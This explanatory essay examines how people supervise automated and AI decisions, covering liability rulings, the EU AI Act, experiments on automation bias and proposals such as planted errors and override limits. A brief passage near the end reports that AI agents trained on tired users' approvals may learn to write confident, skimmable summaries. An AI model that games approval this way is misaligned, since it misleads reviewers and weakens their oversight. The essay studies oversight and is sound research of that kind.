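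A Florida jury divided the blame differently in a civil case against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

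In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla thinks it would owe at most $172 million under a pretrial agreement, which the plaintiffs interpret differently.

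The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for the crash but about 74% of the damages ($243 million of $329 million). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The first objection is weak because the percentages divide responsibility for the crash, whereas punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct. A company can behave badly and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who wasn't looking. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment is for the courts to decide. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wants the verdict overturned, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

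The two cases concern different kinds of law, so they don't show that the law moved between 2018 and 2025 from punishing supervisors to punishing manufacturers. A civil jury can divide responsibility, giving a driver 67% and a company the rest. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and one person's guilt isn't reduced because someone else was also careless. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial instead of settling, a jury might well have made Uber pay most of the damages while Vasquez still faced the criminal charge.

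Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the driver and the car had made mistakes. The Florida jurors did assign most of the responsibility to the human, as the experiments suggest, but they were not lenient towards Tesla. One verdict can't refute a claim about juries in general, but it does show that an inattentive driver doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer from liability.

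### What the EU asks of supervisors and their employers

Courts usually assign liability after somebody has been hurt. The EU's AI Act instead sets out in advance what supervision organisations must provide for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately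 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the systems. If they have reason to think a system poses a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

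These duties cover three of the four steps of a refusal fairly well. Training and a clear display can help a supervisor notice a harmful decision and judge it, and a stop button lets her act. The Act does much less to make her see stopping the decision as her responsibility. It requires an organisation to make refusal possible but doesn't oblige her to refuse, and its fines fall on providers and deployers rather than on an employee who approves a harmful decision.

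Article 26 would have made a difference in some of the Polish job centres, if their software had counted as high-risk. A manager who forbids counsellors to change a classification has plainly not given them the authority the article requires. The article would have been harder to use against Australia's debt agency, where employees could stop a notice but had targets that rewarded them for sending it. A regulator would have had to argue that the targets deprived employees of the support it requires.

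Most organisations do not have to comply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Commanders and the law of war

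Command responsibility is an older military rule for people who fail to stop harm. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes he never ordered. He must have had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, known or had reason to know about them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them or have them investigated. The rule looks well suited to supervisors because it holds the commander liable for failing to act.

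Command responsibility fits people who supervise soldiers better than people who supervise machines. It requires that the forces under a commander committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent. If targeting software misidentifies a shopkeeper as a militant of the same name and a drone kills the shopkeeper, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent, because the software has no intent in the legal sense.

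An officer who approves a strike knowing that the target is a civilian can be guilty of a crime, as can a commander who orders such strikes, and a state may owe compensation for what its armed forces do. But an officer often lacks the required intent if she honestly believes the software, even after a check of only 20 seconds. If she opened the intelligence file, saw the mistake and approved the strike anyway, she could be convicted because she knew. She may therefore be easier to convict than an officer who never opened the file, although a court might treat deliberate ignorance as a kind of knowledge.

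The engineer Mary Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that no algorithm can anticipate everything that might happen in a war, so military software will sometimes give bad advice and people will still have to judge it. If the software also makes them feel less responsible for what they approve, accountability may erode. An army that relies on a legal threat to keep officers careful would then be threatening people who don't see the killing as their own act.

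### Whether accountability makes people intervene

Supporters of accountability hope that supervisors who expect to answer for their decisions will check them more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They had students fly a simulated flight with a fallible automated aid and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than the others.

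Holding supervisors accountable for their accuracy gives them a reason to read the file, whereas making them justify their speed gives them a reason to skip it.

Accountability had a less clear effect on experienced pilots. *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this in an analysis they did afterwards. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an employer's announcement that supervisors are accountable may not make them feel it.

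A smaller experiment suggests that accountability might help most when the machine is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid only when they were not held accountable.

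These experiments are mainly about checking, and nobody in them had to stop a decision that a manager wanted to go through. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability in general and concluded that being accountable makes people think more self-critically mainly when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. A supervisor usually knows what her manager wants. If he wants a short queue, having to explain herself to him could make her more compliant rather than more careful.

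Accountability can also discourage refusals if the two possible mistakes have different consequences for her. Suppose a benefits supervisor thinks there is a probability p that ending a man's payments would be wrong. If she stops the decision and it was sound, her manager gives her an amount of blame S. If she lets it through and it was wrong, she gets an amount L, but only if someone discovers the mistake, which happens with probability d. A supervisor who just wants to avoid blame will stop the decision when

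p × d × L > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S ÷ (S + d × L)

If letting a wrong decision through and needlessly delaying a correct one bring equal blame and are always discovered, a supervisor minimizes her expected blame by stopping a decision whenever she is more than 50% sure that it's wrong. If only one wrongly treated claimant in ten appeals, but her manager sees every needless delay, her threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If wrongly ending a claimant's payments does nine times as much harm as a needless delay, the best threshold for the public is only 10%. So when she is 60% sure that the decision is wrong, letting it through is safer for her, even though stopping it would be better for the public.

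Doubling the blame for both needless stops and missed harm leaves the supervisor's threshold for stopping a decision at 91%. She may look at the file more carefully, as the students did, but once she has estimated the odds of harm, she is no more willing to step in. To make her more willing, her employer would have to blame her less for needless stops or find more of the harmful decisions she let through.

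The experiments on blame suggest that outsiders add only a little to this problem. If every mistake were discovered and drew the blame ratings from the first study by Awad and colleagues, about 85 and 76, the threshold would be 53%. Most of the pressure to approve would have to come from which mistakes are discovered and how an employer treats them. Awad and colleagues still worry that people will adapt to avoid blame, for example by deciding not to correct a machine's error. They also mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores so that they will seem less responsible if a released defendant commits a crime.

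### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

A law that relies on human supervisors might do more for the system's owner than for the public if supervisors often miss harm, feel only partly responsible for it and have reasons to let it through. Ben Green, who co-wrote the early experiments on risk scores, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that, by assuming people can provide it, the policies let governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms with a false sense of security and shift responsibility for failures from agencies and vendors to the staff who work with the software.

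Spatola makes a related complaint about workplaces, where oversight can become just for show and the human is responsible only on paper. The drone experiment gives this worry some support. Its participants were more accurate only when the software left them nothing to choose, and the researchers ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case. The person would be there to take responsibility for a decision the software had already made.

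Green's first claim is too sweeping if it means that people can't improve on an algorithm. The call workers in Allegheny County did so by reducing racial disparities, although they worked in favourable conditions. Sterz and colleagues would answer that the law should require such conditions rather than give up on supervisors. The AI Act tries to do this by requiring that supervisors have training and authority. But the Allegheny workers were operators with years of practice, and Green could fairly question whether many agencies that write "human oversight" into a policy will pay for anything similar.

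A different reply is that people in an automated process are useful for more than catching mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as slowing the process down, treating the person affected with dignity, and giving her someone to hold to account. They don't think these roles justify having a human in every loop, and they want lawmakers to say which role a person should fill. A man who loses his disability payments may reasonably want to explain his situation to a human being, even one who rarely overrules the software. But Green's criticism still applies to a policy that promises to catch errors and provides only a sympathetic listener.

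The evidence on his second claim is mixed. Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less when a human was supposed to be watching it, so a supervisor could protect a vendor from blame. After the death in Tempe, only the supervisor was convicted of a crime. But the Florida jury found Tesla liable even though the driver admitted not watching the road, so a human supervisor doesn't always shield the company from liability. Government agencies may be better protected than carmakers, because people harmed by a benefits decision can seldom afford a long lawsuit.

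Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its staff can supervise it as planned, before submitting the proposal for public review. He does not propose running algorithms without human supervisors. One objection is that a review board can approve systems as carelessly as a supervisor approves cases. But a board decides before anyone has been harmed, and it can reject the whole system. It also has more time than a supervisor with a queue, and it could ask the agency to plant known mistakes and count how many the staff catch.

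## What has been tried to make supervisors refuse more often

An agency whose staff approve planted mistakes could easily make things worse by telling them to overrule the software more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A measure helps only if it leads supervisors to stop more harmful decisions without also stopping many harmless ones.

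Most measures researchers have tested aim to help supervisors notice a harmful decision or judge it correctly. Measures to make supervisors see stopping harmful decisions as their job, or to make it safer for them to act, are mostly still proposals.

### Training people on failures

Supervisors of reliable software get little practice at noticing its failures, but a trainer can stage some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students who monitored a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected.

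In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed another. At its first miss, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The training is still useful if the first failure could kill someone. It may be even more useful for supervisors who never find out what they missed, because they can't learn from real failures.

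The training had no effect on how students handled the wrong diagnosis. About 74% followed it, in roughly equal shares from both groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the system more while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. If an agency trains its benefits reviewers only on wrong recommendations, they probably won't look harder at the files the software never flags.

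In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger version of the experiment with 88 students in 2010. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The number of correct diagnoses in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. The effect of an early failure can therefore last for about two hours, but it is unclear whether it lasts for months.

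Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw, like the Volvo drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it. A record that a supervisor opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that she considered what was in it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from the same period, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the Berlin experiments, where training reduced some errors but not others.

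### Planting harmful decisions in ordinary work

Employers can also keep staging failures after training ends. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback that their ordinary work seldom provides, both of which should help them notice real threats.

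Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much planted cases could help. The supervisor modelled earlier, with a sensitivity of 2, catches only about 10% of harmful decisions when they make up 10 in every 1,000. Suppose her employer adds 90 planted harmful decisions that she can't tell from real ones. There are now 990 harmless decisions and 100 that she ought to stop, so β falls from 99 to 9.9 and she catches about 44% of the harmful decisions, or about four of the ten real ones instead of one. But she also needlessly stops about 16 harmless decisions instead of fewer than one, and she has 90 more files to read.

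The calculation assumes that rarity makes the supervisor cautious. Yan's experiment casts doubt on this, since people who saw mostly overreaching actions blocked no more of them than people who saw a mixture. But Yan's participants received no feedback on what they had missed. Such feedback may be a large part of what helps people catch more, as it seems to have been for the programmers who caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results.

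In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose using planted errors to test people who review the decisions of AI agents. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The paper reviews other research and tests nothing itself. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might then concentrate on recognising the tests. An employer would also have to make sure that a planted decision can't take effect if a reviewer approves it.

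### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more harmful decisions than one reviewer would, provided they miss different things. If each catches 40% of harmful decisions independently, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If they read the same summary and overlook the same problems, together they still catch 40%.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. The crews were about as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that automation bias affects both teams and individuals. A crew member can easily assume that the other is checking, and both look at the same aid.

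These results concern people who worked side by side. An organisation could instead give the second reviewer different evidence and hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached her own. The drawback is that a supervisor who is sure of the harm but afraid to act may need a colleague she can see, since Milgram's participants were far more willing to defy the experimenter when they saw two others do it. A second reviewer might make it easier to act while making each reviewer feel less responsible. The crew experiment could not separate these effects, because nobody in it had to defy anyone.

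### Explaining the machine's reasons

Explanations are meant to help a supervisor judge a decision she is already looking at. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) tested whether they do. Gallaga describes the study in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. An AI system predicted from 134,436 short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants then read biographies and decided whether to override the AI. Explanations showed them which words had influenced its predictions, such as "research" and "schools", or "he" and "she".

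Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words about gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than those they made when it highlighted words relevant to the job. De-Arteaga says the explanations did not make decisions better or fairer.

One explanation may be that an AI can reach a correct answer for a bad reason. An AI that labels a woman a teacher because her biography contains "she" has treated her unfairly, but she may still be a teacher. If she is, a participant who changes the label to "professor" makes it wrong. It would be better to ignore the AI and decide from the biography, but people who have just seen its answer may find that hard.

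In the later experiment by the Joint Research Centre, professionals overrode the discriminatory AI no more often than the fair one, even though the screen showed its bias. Explanations can also steer people's attention. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people unknowingly give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights, even when policy requires them to consider everything relevant.

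AI agents have made the problem worse because there is much more to explain. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this trivial question, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. An agent's own account of its reasoning is shorter, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong.

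Checking the record of an agent's steps can reveal errors that checking its answer misses. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer was close enough to pass the scientists' check. They found the error only when they examined its steps: it had used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group, and that fly happened to be near the average. The scientists knew how to do the analysis themselves and had time to examine the steps.

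### Limiting the number of overrides

Employers who let staff override software freely get bad overrides as well as good ones. If they forbid overrides, they lose the benefit of any information that only the staff have, and may also make people less willing to use the software. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully. The share rose by 7 percentage points when a human could stay involved, but human involvement made decisions less accurate.

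*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large Chinese vending-machine retailer with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products. Software decided how much stock to send to each machine. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and the rest worked under a compromise that let them reduce its order for at most two products per machine.

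| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% less | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% less | No harm to sales |

With the limit, workers achieved about two thirds of the reduction in stock without losing sales. Zhao and colleagues found that the workers chose better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives, and products whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, a rule tailored to the circumstances raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%.

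A limit on overrides can improve judgement because it forces people to compare their reasons for overriding. Suppose a worker thinks that six products in a machine are overstocked. She suspects two of them because she knows that the school next door has closed for the summer, and she is guessing about the other four. With no limit she can act on all six, but with a limit of two she has a good reason to choose the two she knows something about. This explanation fits the finding that experienced workers gained most, since they presumably know better which of their hunches to trust.

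Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should ration a fixed number of overrides to do the most good. She should use one now only if the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect, τ is the number of decisions left including this one, and k is the number of overrides left. The expression is the value of still having that override for later decisions. When a few overrides matter far more than the rest, the model tells her to be patient and save them.

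A limit on overrides can give supervisors a good reason to let a harmful decision through, because they may need the override for a worse one later. Suppose a benefits supervisor has two decisions left and one override. For each decision, there is an 80% chance that stopping it would achieve nothing, a 15% chance that it would save a claimant €100, and a 5% chance that it would save one €2,000. Keeping the override for the last decision would therefore save claimants 0.15 × €100 + 0.05 × €2,000 = €115 on average. If the first decision wrongly costs a claimant €100, she does best to let it through, even though she recognizes the harm and would like to stop it.

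Saving overrides for harmful decisions isn't enough if those decisions come in clusters. Suppose a system makes an average of two harmful decisions a day, at random times, and its supervisor is allowed to stop two a day. Even if she recognises every harmful decision, about 27% will get through, because some days will have three or more. If a software fault produces 50 wrongful decisions in one morning, she can stop only two. Uncorrected mistakes in stocking a vending machine leave it with too much tea, but the harm is more serious in a benefits office, where they leave people without an income.

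People may also use up their overrides too early. In homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers can override the usual rule to give a household scarce transitional housing instead of emergency shelter. No rule capped these overrides, but the shortage of housing limited them. Pokharel and colleagues found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, and became more common when places opened up. They caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing.

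The Chinese limit applied only to reductions, which suggests a safer version in which an agency limits only the overrides that expose people to harm. A benefits supervisor, for example, could restore as many payments as she liked but end only a few that the software would have continued. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on harmful decisions, and it would be hard to write for bail, where both detaining and releasing someone can do harm.

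### Authority, time and protection for dissent

Supervisors cannot act on better judgement if their managers forbid overrides. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, recommend that an organisation using AI agents specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, or contest its output before anyone relies on it. They also recommend that the organisation treat this work as part of the job, provide time, training and staff for it, and give people a way to escalate concerns. They want access to incident records arranged in advance, so that the organisation does not depend on the vendor's goodwill.

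Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that reviewers should not benefit from what they approve, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They recommend rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers would also write down their own view before seeing the agent's, which would create a record of disagreements. Passi worked on both papers, which helps explain why they agree.

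Neither paper measures whether its recommendations lead to more refusals. For some of them, there is at least related evidence.

| Proposal | Step it could strengthen | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority to halt the system | Taking the decision as one's own; acting | Polish counsellors could not correct classifications where managers banned overrides |
| Time set aside for review | Noticing; judging | Allegheny County's workers had time to read the records, while many Spanish officers did not |
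| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | Judging | No overall improvement in the heart-sound experiment |
| Regular practice without the machine | Noticing; judging | Allegheny County's workers had learned the job before the tool arrived |

The evidence for authority, time and practice comes from workplaces that differed in many other ways. Recording a view first is the only one of the four proposals that has been tested in an experiment, where it did not work.

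People who supervise software seem to want a clearer role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. When asked what would help, participants said they wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI decided, contribute something that mattered, and talk to other reviewers. The workshops did not test whether any of this would help them catch more mistakes.

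Formal authority to halt a system also doesn't protect supervisors from blame when they use it. In the earlier model of blame, a supervisor must be 91% sure that a decision is wrong before stopping it is safer for her than letting it through. Halving the blame for needless stops lowers that threshold to 83%. To lower it to 50%, her employer would have to remove nine tenths of the original blame. A written promise that nobody will suffer for stopping a decision in good faith might achieve this if staff believed it. Their belief would probably depend on what happened to the last person who tried to stop one.

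A supervisor who has recorded an objection can later prove that she raised it, which makes it harder to use her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. But a manager can use the same log to count how often she has held up the queue. Protecting dissent would therefore require rules about who may read the log and for what purpose, similar to those needed for the results of planted tests.

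Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, so some supervisors may resist these measures. They also describe how careless approval could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

### Limiting the system instead

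These measures all try to improve the supervisor. Critics of supervision would rather limit what the system can do, so that preventing harm doesn't depend on a person's attention. *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls the person at the stop button "a fragile instrument". It points out that the EU's AI Act requires such a button without specifying who may press it, on what evidence, or what follows if they press it wrongly or too late. It argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person, or one that overrides the person, as certified flight-control systems already do.

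The death in Tempe supports this view, because Uber had disabled emergency braking that might have prevented it. Anthropic's automated command check also blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's human testers did.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) makes a similar case with a simulation of AI shopping agents, which online platforms and sellers learn to exploit. Together, their tactics raised the study's measure of harm to consumers by 37.1%. When consumers ignored the agent and chose for themselves in one purchase out of five, the increase was still 29.7%, and when they did so for half of their purchases, it was 15.1%. The study recommends correcting the agents' tendency to favour products in certain positions. Real supervisors who intervened equally often would probably prevent less harm, because the simulated consumers always chose the best product when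 they overrode the agent.

A limit works only against harms that somebody foresaw, and it can cause harm itself. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. AI agents are harder to limit in advance than an aircraft's controls, because developers build them to work out how to do tasks that nobody has listed.

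*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long task. It proposes requiring human decisions according to how risky an action is and how easily someone could reverse it, and relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This would save supervisors' attention for the decisions that matter most, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause rare harms. An agent with a 1% chance of doing harm on each action still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without doing any.

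Programmed limits and human supervisors can also make up for each other's failures. A benefits agency could program its software so that it cannot end anyone's payments while their file contains an unread letter. This rule would have protected the man who missed his appointment because he was in hospital, even if the supervisor was tired or afraid of her manager. But if the hospital never sent the letter, the rule would not protect him, and someone would have to phone him to ask why he hadn't come.
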